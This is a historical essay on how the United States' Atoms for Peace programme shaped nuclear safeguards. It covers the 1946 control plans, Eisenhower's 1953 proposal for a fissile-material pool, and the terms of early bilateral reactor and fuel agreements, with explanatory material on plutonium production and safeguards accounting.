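# Atoms for Peace and how the United States shaped nuclear safeguards, 1953 to 2026

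## Before 1953: how civil nuclear technology can serve a weapons programme, and the first plans for control

Atoms for Peace was the American policy of offering other countries nuclear reactors, fuel and training in return for a promise to use them peacefully and, as the policy took shape, a right to inspect. It was named after a speech President Dwight Eisenhower gave at the United Nations in December 1953. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, grew out of Atoms for Peace, as did most of today's nuclear safeguards. These safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections used to check whether a country is turning nuclear material it has declared peaceful into weapons.

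When the United States made its Atoms for Peace offer in 1953, it could supply more nuclear technology and material than any other country, although the Soviet Union and Britain already had the bomb and were close to running power reactors. The safeguards rules remained in place after the American lead shrank. The question throughout this history is how far those rules resulted from that lead and how far they resulted from other causes, such as the shared US and Soviet interest in keeping the bomb from spreading.

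### Uranium, plutonium and the amount that makes a bomb

Safeguards exist because civil and military nuclear programmes use the same materials and, for many of the production steps, the same plants. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235 and 99.3% uranium-238. Of these, only uranium-235 is fissile, meaning that even slow neutrons can split its nucleus. Each split releases more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Some reactors run on natural uranium. According to *Applications of Fission* (2024), most modern ones need enriched uranium, in which the share of uranium-235 has been raised to between 2 and 5%.

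Weapons-grade uranium is around 90% uranium-235, but the IAEA (2022), in its *Safeguards Glossary*, classes anything above 20% as "high enriched" and counts it as material for direct use in a bomb. Centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier, have no built-in limit at either level. Rajaraman (2008), in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, describes an Indian plant that probably made submarine fuel of 20 to 40%, and notes that its operators could in principle rearrange the same centrifuges to reach 90%.

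Plutonium can be used to make a bomb without an enrichment plant. It barely exists in nature, but reactors make it when a uranium-238 nucleus in the fuel captures a neutron, becomes uranium-239, and decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which is fissile. This happens in any reactor with uranium-238 in its fuel, whatever the owner intends. (Thorium turns into a third fissile material, uranium-233, in much the same way.) If operators remove the fuel after a short time, its plutonium is almost pure plutonium-239, as the US National Academies explain. A longer stay builds up heavier kinds of plutonium that make a bomb harder to design. Rajaraman writes that a weapon can still use plutonium from ordinary power reactors, with extra care and some loss of explosive power.

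Plutonium in used fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste and cannot be used in a weapon until it is separated. Reprocessing separates it chemically. A country with a reactor but no reprocessing plant therefore has plutonium it cannot yet use, which is why governments have always worried more about reprocessing and enrichment plants than about reactors.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of each material, roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb, allowing for losses in the process. It also estimates how long a country would take to convert the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else it needed.

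| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months |
| High enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| Natural or low enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (about 10 tonnes of natural uranium) | 3 to 12 months |

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies has pointed out that these amounts are not the minimum a bomb requires, although people often assume they are. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, held 6.1 kg of plutonium, according to *Broken Arrows* (2009).

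A short calculation shows what a modest reactor can do. For a reactor that burns natural uranium:

plutonium per year (grams) ≈ thermal power (megawatts) × full-power days × 0.9

A 40-megawatt reactor that runs at full power 80% of the time, or 292 days a year, makes about 10.5 kg of plutonium a year, somewhat more than one significant quantity. The calculation is 40 megawatts × 292 days × 0.9 grams per megawatt-day.

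That number counts the reactor's power as heat, not electricity. It also uses Rajaraman's figure of 0.9 grams per megawatt-day, which is for heavy-water reactors whose operators remove the fuel early, after drawing about 1,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne. An operator who wanted cheap electricity would leave the fuel in longer, and the yield would fall to a little over half a gram per megawatt-day, or about 6 kg a year for the same reactor. To recover the plutonium, the operator would still have to let about 12 tonnes of fuel cool and put it through a reprocessing plant.

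The first Soviet production reactor gives a rough check on the rule. Its operators ran it at 140 to 190 megawatts, depending on the season, and produced up to 130 to 140 grams of plutonium a day, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010). The rule predicts 126 to 171 grams, which is close at the lower power and somewhat too high at the upper.

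### What accounting, seals and inspections can detect

A safeguards system is bookkeeping before it is anything else. The operator of a plant keeps a ledger of nuclear material, and from time to time counts or measures everything on hand. Inspectors then check one sum:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Reactor fuel comes in assemblies that a person can count, so the amount unaccounted for should be zero, and any other result needs explaining. At a reprocessing plant the plutonium is in solutions and powders, and some of it clings to pipes. The amount unaccounted for is almost never zero there, because every measurement carries an error. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard error of about 1% of the material in the balance. If a plant handled only the 10 kg from the reactor above, the error would be 100 grams, and a theft of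 8 kg would be obvious. At a plant that separates 800 kg a year, the error is 8 kg. Measurement error alone would then produce an apparent loss of at least 8 kg, enough for a bomb, in about one yearly balance out of six. Accounting therefore becomes less able to detect such a theft as the industry grows. Drawing up the balance more often helps but does not solve the problem.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between measurements. A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, and if it is intact, the inspector does not need to measure the contents again. A camera records movements while no inspector is there. Neither measures how much material is inside, so a broken seal gives the agency a reason to measure the contents but does not prove that any are missing.

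To test whether the ledger is accurate, inspectors compare it with shipping papers and operating logs, weigh drums, take samples for the laboratory and measure the gamma rays that each material gives off. At storage pools, they look for the blue glow that distinguishes used fuel under water from items that are not fuel. They make these checks because a theft can be hidden. The agency's list of ways to do so includes dummy fuel, false records, and material borrowed from another plant for the length of an inspection.

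A reactor operator could remove declared fuel, or could place undeclared uranium in or around the core to make extra plutonium. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) identifies both forms of misuse. Counting the declared fuel will not reveal the undeclared uranium, which was never recorded, so inspectors have to rely on cameras, operating records and their knowledge of the plant's design.

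All of these methods start from what a government has declared, so inspectors have no records to audit or seals to check at a secret plant. Safeguards also can't physically stop a government from taking the material. They work as an alarm, which is useful only if it sounds before the bomb is ready and somebody then acts. The people who first thought about the problem saw both weaknesses clearly, and in 1946 these weaknesses led the Americans to propose something much more drastic than inspection.

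### The American plan of 1946

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for enforceable safeguards against the destructive use of atomic energy. In the same declaration, as Carlson and colleagues note, they conceded that no system of safeguards could by itself stop a nation bent on aggression from making atomic weapons. The United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out proposals. Its members were the eleven states on the Security Council, plus Canada when it was not on the Council.

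The United States needed a plan to bring to it. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired a committee that gave the job to five consultants under David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power producer. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. They finished in under eight weeks. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

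The consultants rejected a treaty under which nations would run their own plants, promise not to make bombs and admit inspectors. Acheson's committee agreed, and wrote in its covering letter that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security. The plan divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or run everything dangerous, from uranium supplies to the plants that make fissile material, and leave the rest to nations and private firms. According to the US Department of Energy, Oppenheimer came up with the idea of starting with control of the mines.

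International ownership makes the inspector's job easier because any enrichment plant run by a government is then a violation. If governments may lawfully run such plants, the inspector has to work out what each one is for.

Under the plan, the Americans would have given up their monopoly in stages, sharing scientific information first, then industrial know-how, and the design of the bomb last. The plan did not require them to stop making bombs at the start. The consultants did not expect the monopoly to last, since the basic science was known worldwide and other nations had strong incentives to catch up. Acheson's committee was more optimistic. It estimated that the first disclosures might save a rival as much as a year out of a five-year programme. It also seriously doubted that any country besides Britain and Canada could complete such a programme in five years, but the Soviet Union tested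 a bomb about three and a half years after the committee made this estimate.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the plan to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. He had added a provision that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to shield a violator from punishment. The Soviet Union had made the veto a condition of joining the United Nations. The Soviets also feared that Americans would dominate the new authority (Roehrlich 2018, *Negotiating Verification*). They disliked the plan's sequence too, because the authority would begin by surveying the world's uranium, which would send foreigners around the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. Soviet planners counted on keeping the locations of their factories secret as a defence against atomic attack.

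### The Soviet counter-proposal of 1947

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied within five days by proposing a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each state would police itself under its own laws. That summer, according to a press report of the time (the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*), he told a closed meeting that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

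On 11 June 1947 Gromyko proposed, for the Soviet Union, that nations keep their own mines and plants and that an International Control Commission with its own staff inspect them periodically. The inspectors could enter any facility, check its accounts, weigh and analyse materials, and demand explanations. If they suspected a violation, they could open a special investigation. The Soviet Union rejected permanent inspection because it considered this a form of management. The Security Council would still decide on punishment, so any permanent member could veto it.

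In *A forerunner of the NPT*, the French scientist Goldschmidt (1986) recalls writing to his colleagues in Paris the day after the Soviet proposal that the odds of an agreement had improved from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. The Western majority discussed the plan at only a few meetings. Goldschmidt and experts from Britain, Canada and China drafted the assessment, and the commission rejected the plan on 5 April 1948 by nine votes to two. The experts held that it would not prevent the diversion of material, could not find clandestine plants and provided no prompt enforcement. They also objected to the Soviet timetable, under which the ban on atomic weapons had to take effect before the inspection treaty was concluded.

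Critics of the Soviet proposal were right on the technical points, including that periodic visits to declared plants do not uncover hidden ones. Yet two decades later, much the same design became the basis of the comprehensive safeguards that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires: national plants, material accounts, periodic inspection, special inspections on suspicion, and a guaranteed right to peaceful research. The Soviet proposal went further in some respects, because it would also have covered uranium mines, which the later rules largely do not cover, and would have applied to the great powers.

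Goldschmidt later wondered whether the West had missed a unique chance, though he doubted that the two sides could have completed a treaty during the Cold War. He also accepted that Soviet leaders may have made the offer because they were sure the West would refuse. That suspicion is hard to dismiss, because Moscow risked little by promising to open its plants at some point after the Americans had scrapped their bombs.

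In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, the only nuclear plants of industrial size and a reliable majority on the commission, but it got none of what it asked for. Its technical lead gave it no leverage over the Soviet Union, the one country whose consent it needed, because the Soviets were building their own plants and wanted nothing that the Americans were willing to hand over early. The inspection system eventually adopted was closer to the Soviet draft than to the American one.

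### Secrecy and the first Soviet bomb

Congress had meanwhile taken the opposite course from Acheson's committee. In July 1946 it passed the Atomic Energy Act, which barred the exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation until Congress declared that effective international safeguards were in place. With the UN talks stuck, the ban was indefinite. It applied even to Britain, whose scientists had worked on the wartime bomb. In Goldschmidt's view, the Act isolated the United States and pushed other countries towards programmes of their own. His chief example is Britain, whose government, cut off from American help, secretly decided in January 1947 to make nuclear weapons.

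The law did not hold the Soviet Union back either. The first Soviet reactor started up in the last week of December 1946, days before the vote on the Baruch Plan, but the diplomats in New York did not know about it. Most scientific experts had estimated that Moscow would need three to six years to produce a bomb. Governments disbelieved or forgot the forecast, and Goldschmidt admits that many scientists kept treating a Soviet bomb as several years away even as time passed.

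The UN commission reported in May 1948, after more than 200 meetings, that it had reached an impasse. It was still deadlocked in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and ended the monopoly that the American plan had depended on. The General Assembly dissolved the commission in January 1952. Britain tested its own bomb that October, while the American ban on sharing was still in force.

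## 1953 to 1954: how large the American lead was, and why Washington chose to share

When Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had roughly ten times as many atomic bombs as the Soviet Union and a much larger uranium enrichment industry. It did not clearly lead in power reactors, and it relied on other countries for much of its uranium ore. These differences matter because a supplier can attach conditions only to what buyers cannot easily get elsewhere.

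### The lead in bombs, enriched fuel, reactors and ore

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1953 | about 1,170 | about 120 | a handful at most | none |
| Enrichment plants (start of operation) | Oak Ridge (1945), Paducah (1952), Portsmouth (1954) | Urals (1949), Siberia (1953) | Capenhurst (high enriched uranium from 1954) | none |
| Nuclear power station feeding a grid | Shippingport, December 1957, 60 megawatts | Obninsk, June 1954, 5 megawatts | Calder Hall, August 1956, about 40 megawatts from its first reactor | Rolphton, 1962, about 20 megawatts |
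| Uranium ore | more imported than mined at home as late as 1955 | own mines, East Germany, Czechoslovakia | joint purchases with the United States, mainly from the Belgian Congo and South Africa | own mines, with exports to the United States |

The US government later declassified its own bomb count, but the Soviet number is an outside estimate. It fits the forecast in the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), a strategy paper written after the first Soviet test, which predicted 70 to 135 Soviet bombs by the middle of 1953 and 200 a year later. Nobody was going to export bombs, so this lead gave the Americans nothing to offer a partner, but the plan Eisenhower took to the United Nations depended on the difference between the two stockpiles.

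The United States was strongest in enriched uranium. Britain and the Soviet Union could make it, but they wanted most of what they made for weapons. Governments' pledges to the new IAEA were one sign of the gap. Eisenhower promised 5,000 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to the *Joint Progress Report (State Department and AEC) on Implementation of NSC 5507/2* (1957). The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms and Britain 20. Pledges reflect willingness as well as capacity, so American output was probably less than a hundred times Soviet output. Even so, a country outside the Soviet bloc that wanted to run a reactor on enriched uranium could, in practice, buy the fuel only from the United States.

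A government could instead choose a reactor that burned natural uranium, as the British and Canadian designs did. It would then need no enrichment plant and no American fuel, provided it could find uranium and either heavy water or very pure graphite. In 1957 the two American agencies reported that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, seemed to be planning for domestic or uncontrolled sources of nuclear material, which would leave them relatively free of American influence. France and Germany showed similar interests, although both were also attracted to enriched-uranium reactors.

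The United States was the third country to connect a nuclear power station to the grid. American experimental reactors had made small amounts of electricity since 1951, but the Soviet station at Obninsk and the British one at Calder Hall were both running before Shippingport, in Pennsylvania. The two agencies objected to judging the race by electricity output. They argued that countries short of coal and oil had more reason to build early, and that the British and Soviet reactors were "dual purpose", meaning that they made plutonium as well as electricity. The United States, by contrast, was developing ten types of reactor at once, a broader effort than any other country's. The agencies were assessing their own programme, but their point about Calder Hall was fair, since its main purpose was to make plutonium for British bombs.

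Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how large the American lead in nuclear power was. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records an exchange on 10 February 1955 between Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Radford thought people generally believed the country was more advanced in nuclear power than it was. Strauss replied that it was more advanced than many people realised. Strauss ran the programme and knew it better, but he also had the most reason to praise it.

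Ore was the weakest part of the American position. In 1955 the United States mined about 2,500 tonnes of uranium oxide and imported about 3,400. Domestic production was rising fast, and by early 1957 the two agencies thought that domestic mines and foreign contracts together would cover all foreseeable needs through 1966, but they still wanted access to foreign ore after that. Foreign mine owners could in principle sell natural uranium to anyone without asking for inspection. Canada, however, told prospective buyers that it planned to require safeguards in its uranium contracts, and according to the two agencies it did so on its own initiative.

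### From the consultants' panel to Operation Candor

The thinking that led to Atoms for Peace began under Eisenhower's predecessor, Harry Truman. In April 1952 Truman's government appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. The panel reported in January 1953, just as Eisenhower took office. NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower’s Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes how the report led to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech.

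The planners of 1946 had feared any bomb at all in the wrong hands, but the panel worried about the size of stockpiles. An attacker would need a large stockpile to destroy the other side's economy in one blow, because many bombers would be shot down or miss. Officials writing NSC 68 had assumed that about half of the Soviet bombs would reach their targets, so 200 would be enough to hit a hundred American cities. The panel estimated that the Soviet Union might be able to wreck the American economy beyond recovery with as few as 600 bombs, or might need 15,000 if American air defences performed as well as anyone could hope. It could have 600 within a few years. The panel feared that as that moment approached, either government might be tempted to strike before the other was ready.

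The panel's members concluded that an agreement should aim to keep stockpiles and bomber fleets too small to deliver a knockout blow. They thought the Soviets would reject any plan that required intrusive inspection, as they had rejected the Baruch Plan. They also wanted the government to be much franker with the American public and with Moscow about the effects of the arms race. Oppenheimer briefed the new administration and published some of the panel's findings in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1953.

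Eisenhower took up the advice to be frank and ordered a series of speeches on the nuclear facts. His staff called the project Operation Candor. C. D. Jackson, a magazine publisher who had become the president's adviser on psychological warfare, ran it with help from Strauss. In April 1953 Eisenhower gave his speech "The Chance for Peace", which mentioned international control of atomic energy but gave little detail. The drafts that followed described the effects of nuclear war at length and offered no way out. Jackson and others found them too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them.

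In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with a yield of 0.4 megatons, about twenty times that of its first. Eisenhower understood that this was a step towards a full hydrogen bomb, and that more powerful weapons would bring the knockout date closer. That same month, by Jackson's account, the president suggested the offer that had been missing from the planned speech, an international pool of nuclear material. Jackson gave this account in a February 1955 letter to a journalist, summarised in the Eisenhower Foundation's *C. D. Jackson Explains the Origins and Development*. He said that discussion of a big atomic speech had started earlier in 1953, but that the idea of the pool came from Eisenhower, in a message to Strauss. Jackson was an interested witness who wanted the president to get the credit, but no one has put forward a better claimant.

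### How the pool of fissile material would have worked

Robert Cutler, the president's national security adviser, put the proposal to Strauss in a memorandum that September. The United States and the Soviet Union would each give the United Nations the same amount of fissile material for peaceful use. Washington would choose an amount it could easily spare and Moscow would find hard to match.

Equal contributions widen the ratio between unequal stocks. If one side has A, the other has a smaller stock B, and each gives up x, which is less than B, then:

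(A − x) ÷ (B − x) > A ÷ B

If each side had given up enough material for 60 bombs in 1953, the American stock would have fallen from 1,170 bombs' worth to 1,110, and the Soviet stock from 120 to 60. The American advantage would have grown from just under 10:1 to 18.5:1, although the difference would still have been 1,050 bombs' worth.

The planners cared even more about the Soviet total than about the ratio, because the panel had warned of what Moscow could do with 600 bombs. Each Soviet contribution would delay Moscow in reaching that number, while the United States, with far more production plants, could replace what it gave away. NuclearPolicy101 reports that Eisenhower and his staff called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor".

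According to the Eisenhower Foundation's *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss replied on 17 September that the pool deserved more study but was impractical for the time being, because nobody knew how much material the Soviet Union had or how fast it was making more. This objection was serious because, if the Soviet stock was larger than the Americans thought, a contribution meant to deplete it would barely reduce it. Strauss also warned the president that hydrogen bombs need much less fissile material for a given explosive power, so a pool would do little to delay a Soviet Union that had mastered them.

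A bank of bomb material would be a tempting target, so Strauss suggested dissolving the material in so much liquid that a thief would have to steal a supertanker full of it to make a single bomb.

Eisenhower went ahead, and his staff spent the autumn drafting the speech. Jackson recalled showing the text to British and French leaders before the president flew to New York. On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly, in *Atoms for Peace* (1953), that the American monopoly had ended years before and that other countries would in time learn what the nuclear powers already knew. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, begin jointly contributing natural uranium and fissile material to an International Atomic Energy Agency, to the extent that prudence allowed. The agency would store and guard the material, and experts would find uses for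 it in medicine, agriculture and above all electricity for regions short of power. He said the first contributions would be small and left their ratio to private talks, so the equal shares in Cutler's memorandum never became a public offer.

Eisenhower presented the absence of worldwide inspection as a "great virtue" of the plan, because governments could start without the suspicion that any such system would arouse. The agency could weigh and analyse the material that governments deposited, and did not need to know what they had kept. Soviet leaders would not have to admit foreigners to their factories, which had been one of their main objections in 1946, and the Americans would not have to open theirs. But the agency could not tell whether a contribution had reduced a country's military stock or whether the government had made more material to replace it.

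NuclearPolicy101 points out a second gap in the plan. Eisenhower and Strauss had worked out how to protect the material in the bank but had not considered the plutonium that reactors abroad would make from it. Soviet officials raised the problem when talks on the agency began in 1954. In its original form, Atoms for Peace therefore had almost nothing to do with safeguards as they were later understood.

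### What Congress allowed in 1954

The offer was also illegal under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which still barred the exchange of industrial information with other countries. Congress rewrote the law, and Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on 30 August. American companies could now own reactors under licence, although the government kept ownership of the enriched fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission could send nuclear material abroad, license the export of reactors, and share secret information on reactor development and the production of fissile material, but not on weapon design. A separate provision let the Defense Department give allies some information on the size and effects of atomic weapons, for training and war planning.

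Before any of this help could flow, section 123 required a formal agreement with the partner. The partner had to guarantee three things:

- It would maintain the security safeguards and standards set out in the agreement.
- It would not use the material it received for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for any other military purpose.
- It would not pass material or secret information to unauthorised people, or outside its own jurisdiction, unless the agreement permitted this.

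The president then had to determine in writing that the agreement would promote the common defence and security of the United States and would not put them at unreasonable risk. The text went to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had members from both houses, for thirty days while Congress was in session, but Congress did not have to vote on it.

Section 123 did not mention a right to inspect. The "security safeguards" in the first guarantee chiefly protected secrets and materials from theft, and the peaceful-use guarantee was only a promise. American officials added inspection when they negotiated the agreements. The executive branch therefore decided how strict the rules would be, and it could demand more from one partner than from another. Congress did not write detailed safeguards conditions into section 123 until 1978.

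### The six aims of NSC 5507/2

The administration had made a worldwide promise before it had decided how to keep it. At the meeting of 10 February 1955, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that if the offer turned out to be "a dud and a bluff", the country would be in a very serious position. Cutler thought it "a cruel deception" to promise cheap atomic power to countries that lacked the technology to use it. Eisenhower brushed this aside, saying that their engineers could train while the reactor was under construction, and told his officials not to give up "our great lead". A month later, on 10 March, the Council adopted a revised policy, which its staff circulated as NSC 5507/2. It had six aims:

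1. to maintain American leadership in the peaceful uses of atomic energy, particularly power;
2. to promote its development in friendly countries as rapidly as possible;
3. to promote cohesion within the "free world";
4. to forestall successful Soviet exploitation of the peaceful atom;
5. to assure continued American access to uranium and other source materials;
6. to prevent the diversion of fissile materials to non-peaceful uses.

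Some of these aims conflicted. Rapid development abroad meant more reactors, which would produce more plutonium to monitor. The Council had also written the sixth aim to cover only the fissile material that the United States supplied. Two years later, in 1957, the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission acknowledged that this was too narrow, because they now considered the material made in foreign reactors at least as important. Soviet officials had raised the same objection in 1954.

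### Propaganda, markets and alliances, or arms control

Historians have drawn three different motives from these documents. One is propaganda, and there is plenty of evidence for it. Jackson, who was in charge of the speech, was a specialist in psychological warfare. His letter of 29 December 1953, *The Special Assistant to the President (Jackson) to the President*, written three weeks after the speech, is mostly about publicity. He wanted a half-hour television talk, a friendly diplomat who was neither American nor British to answer the Soviet reply, and a power reactor in Berlin, which would be "absolutely electrifying". The US Information Agency had already ordered a worldwide campaign on 24 December. In its instruction, *President's UN Speech* (1953), the agency told posts abroad to play down the American role and emphasise what atomic energy could do for people in their daily lives.

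The campaign also had a military use. In March 1953 Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on using atomic weapons. Four years later the two agencies said that American help with peaceful nuclear energy had made the country's position on nuclear weapons and testing more acceptable abroad, and they counted this as a substantial achievement.

Eisenhower was open about this motive with his colleagues. At the meeting of 10 March 1955, according to the record of the National Security Council (1955), he said they were proposing many of these measures for their "psychological and political advantages". He asked why the Navy's submarine engine could not go into a merchant ship that would sail around the world as "a travelling showcase".

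The case that Washington shared to gain markets and strengthen alliances rests mainly on NSC 5507/2, which lists leadership, cohesion and access to ore among its aims. In February 1955 Dulles and Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the UN, were alarmed that the Soviets might draw ahead, and Eisenhower wanted quick negotiations with Turkey, an ally short of power. These papers contain much stronger evidence for the alliance motive than for the profit motive. The Treasury and the Budget Bureau wanted the government to sell or lease nuclear material to foreign governments in all but exceptional cases. Eisenhower overruled them and kept the option of giving it away when that better served the national interest. Cutler had told him in February that most power reactors the United States built abroad would need an American subsidy. There was no reactor market to capture in 1953, though American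 companies were proposing reactors for Latin America and the Philippines by 1957. At most, officials were securing a position in a market that might appear later.

NuclearPolicy101 makes the strongest case that Washington's motive was arms control. It argues that the administration was trying to keep the Soviet stockpile too small for a knockout blow, and was much less concerned about new countries getting the bomb. The evidence is the panel's report, the August origin of the pool, and Dulles's 1956 testimony to Congress, in which he said the programme's main attraction was that it would help prevent a Soviet stockpile large enough for a completely devastating attack. The Eisenhower Library gives a gentler version of the same motive, in which the president felt a moral duty to warn the world and offer it a way out.

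Jackson's letter complicates both versions. He told Eisenhower that the speech had really made two proposals, one for private talks on the atomic arms race and one for the pool, which was partly meant to give the talks substance. The State and Defense departments were already quarrelling over the talks. Robert Bowie, for State, read the speech as an offer to negotiate atomic disarmament separately from conventional disarmament. Frank Nash, for Defense, said this would be suicide because the Soviet side had more soldiers and conventional weapons. Jackson calmed the meeting by saying that Eisenhower had never intended to disarm in atomic weapons alone. He added that no talks with the Soviets were meant to interfere with the planned build-up of the American arsenal.

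The arms control on offer would therefore limit the Soviet stockpile while the American one kept growing. This motive explains the pool of 1953 better than propaganda does, since a publicity campaign did not need Cutler's careful choice of quantities. It explains the later programme less well, because none of the six aims of March 1955 was to reduce the Soviet stockpile, and the small contributions Eisenhower had mentioned could not have done so. Dulles's testimony also covered a separate American proposal to stop producing fissile material for weapons, and his argument fits that proposal much better. By 1955 officials were mostly pursuing prestige and closer ties with friendly governments. Both aims gave them a reason to sign agreements quickly, and a partner who knew this could bargain over how much inspection to accept.

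## 1954 to 1960: reactors and fuel offered country by country, with inspection rights

American reactor fuel could not go abroad without a section 123 agreement in force. The first such agreement, with Turkey, took effect on 10 June 1955, and at least seventeen others followed within nine weeks.

James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, circulated progress reports on Atoms for Peace written jointly by the State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. His *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* for the months to June 1958 lists 41 agreements in force. Nineteen took effect in 1955, nine in 1956, nine in 1957 and four in the first half of 1958. The 1955 figure is somewhat low because a few countries, such as Italy and Spain, later replaced a research agreement with a broader one and are listed under the later date. Twenty-nine of the agreements covered research only,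 and twelve covered power reactors. Lay's 1959 *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* lists 43 agreements in June 1959. By October 1960 the total was back to 41, according to Lay's 1960 *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, after Washington let four agreements lapse to encourage those countries to turn to the IAEA.

### What Turkey received and what it promised

Turkey's agreement ran for ten years and covered research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes but no electricity. Its main clauses were:

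- **Information.** The two governments would exchange unclassified information on building, running and using research reactors, and on health and safety.
- **Fuel.** The Atomic Energy Commission would lease enriched uranium to Turkey. Turkey could hold no more than 6 kg of uranium-235 at a time, in uranium enriched to at most 20%, plus whatever the Commission thought necessary to keep the reactor running while used fuel cooled or travelled.
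- **Return.** Turkey had to send used fuel back to the Commission without altering it, which ruled out reprocessing.
- **Peaceful use.** Turkey gave the guarantees that section 123 required.
- **Records and inspection.** Turkey would log the reactor's power and the fuel it consumed, and report every year. If the Commission asked, its representatives could come from time to time to observe the leased material and the reactor.

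The United States leased the fuel and still owned it, so the Commission could respond to a breach by demanding it back and sending no more. But the Commission had no way to collect the fuel if a government refused to return it, and losing a research reactor would have done Turkey little harm.

These safeguards were item-specific. American inspectors could look at the reactor and the fuel the United States had supplied, but had no right to look for other nuclear work in Turkey. Other research agreements followed the same pattern, and Brazil's had the same 6 kg limit.

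### Why the fuel seemed safe

The limit of six kilograms of uranium-235 was about a quarter of the 25 kg that the IAEA later set as a "significant quantity", or one bomb's worth, in highly enriched uranium. At 20% enrichment, it would be mixed with 24 kg of uranium-238, and Turkey would have needed an enrichment plant to concentrate it. Even a plant that lost no uranium-235 would have produced only 6.7 kg of uranium at 90% enrichment.

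Small research reactors also make little plutonium. Many of those the United States helped to pay for had a power of 1 megawatt. Applying the earlier rule for natural-uranium reactors:

1 megawatt × 365 days × 0.9 grams ≈ 330 grams a year

At that rate, a reactor running continuously would need 24 years to make 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity. The actual yield would be lower, because fuel enriched to 20% has less uranium-238 to turn into plutonium for each atom that splits. Turkey also had to return the used fuel with the plutonium inside it.

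The margin was smaller than the 6 kg limit suggests. In 1957 the State Department and Atomic Energy Commission estimated that the extra allowance for fuel in the pipeline tripled the amounts written into the agreements. A 6 kg agreement could therefore involve 18 kg, although some of it would be in transit or too radioactive to handle easily.

In March 1958 the Commission raised the enrichment limit to 90% for uranium it supplied to research and materials-testing reactors, provided that no core held more than 8 kg of uranium-235 and that the country accepted the stricter controls of a power agreement. According to Lay's 1958 report, richer fuel made the reactors more efficient and cheaper to run, and American manufacturers had difficulty making sound fuel elements at 20% enrichment.

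Uranium fuel enriched to 90% produces very little plutonium, but it is already bomb material when it arrives. One core held about 8 kg of uranium-235, a third of the 25 kg that the IAEA later chose as a significant quantity. If fuel in the pipeline tripled that amount too, a country's stock would reach 24 kg, just below the threshold.

### Stricter terms for power reactors

A power reactor needs far more fuel than a research reactor. Japan's power agreement, which took effect in December 1958, allowed it 2,700 kg of uranium-235 over ten years, 450 times the Turkish limit. Japan had asked for 7,000 kg, but the Americans refused to count projects they thought too uncertain.

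Power reactors also make large amounts of plutonium. The Edisonvolta company of Milan had provisionally ordered an American reactor of about 130 megawatts of electricity (roughly 400 megawatts of heat). Even if it made only 0.3 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, a third of the rate used above, and ran for 292 days a year, it would produce about 35 kg a year, enough for four bombs.

The typical power agreement from 1956 onwards gave the Atomic Energy Commission much wider rights. It could review a reactor's design before construction and require operating records. Its inspectors could visit any place and see any data they needed to account for the material. These rights extended to plutonium made from American fuel. According to a summary by the State Department and the Commission, National Security Council policy was that reprocessing should ordinarily take place in American plants or under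 international arrangements that Washington accepted. After a breach, the Commission could suspend or end the agreement and demand the return of material and equipment.

The threat to cut off fuel was also more serious for power reactors, because a government that depended on a reactor for electricity would lose much more than one that used a reactor to train students.

### Fuel, grants, training and the 1955 Geneva conference

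On 22 February 1956 Eisenhower set aside 20,000 kg of uranium-235 for use abroad, from which he later pledged the IAEA its 5,000 kg. Very little of it left the country. Lay's 1960 report gives 486 kg for all shipments up to mid-1959 and another 339 kg by October 1960, together about 4% of the reserve. (The previous year's report had put the earlier shipments at only 286 kg.)

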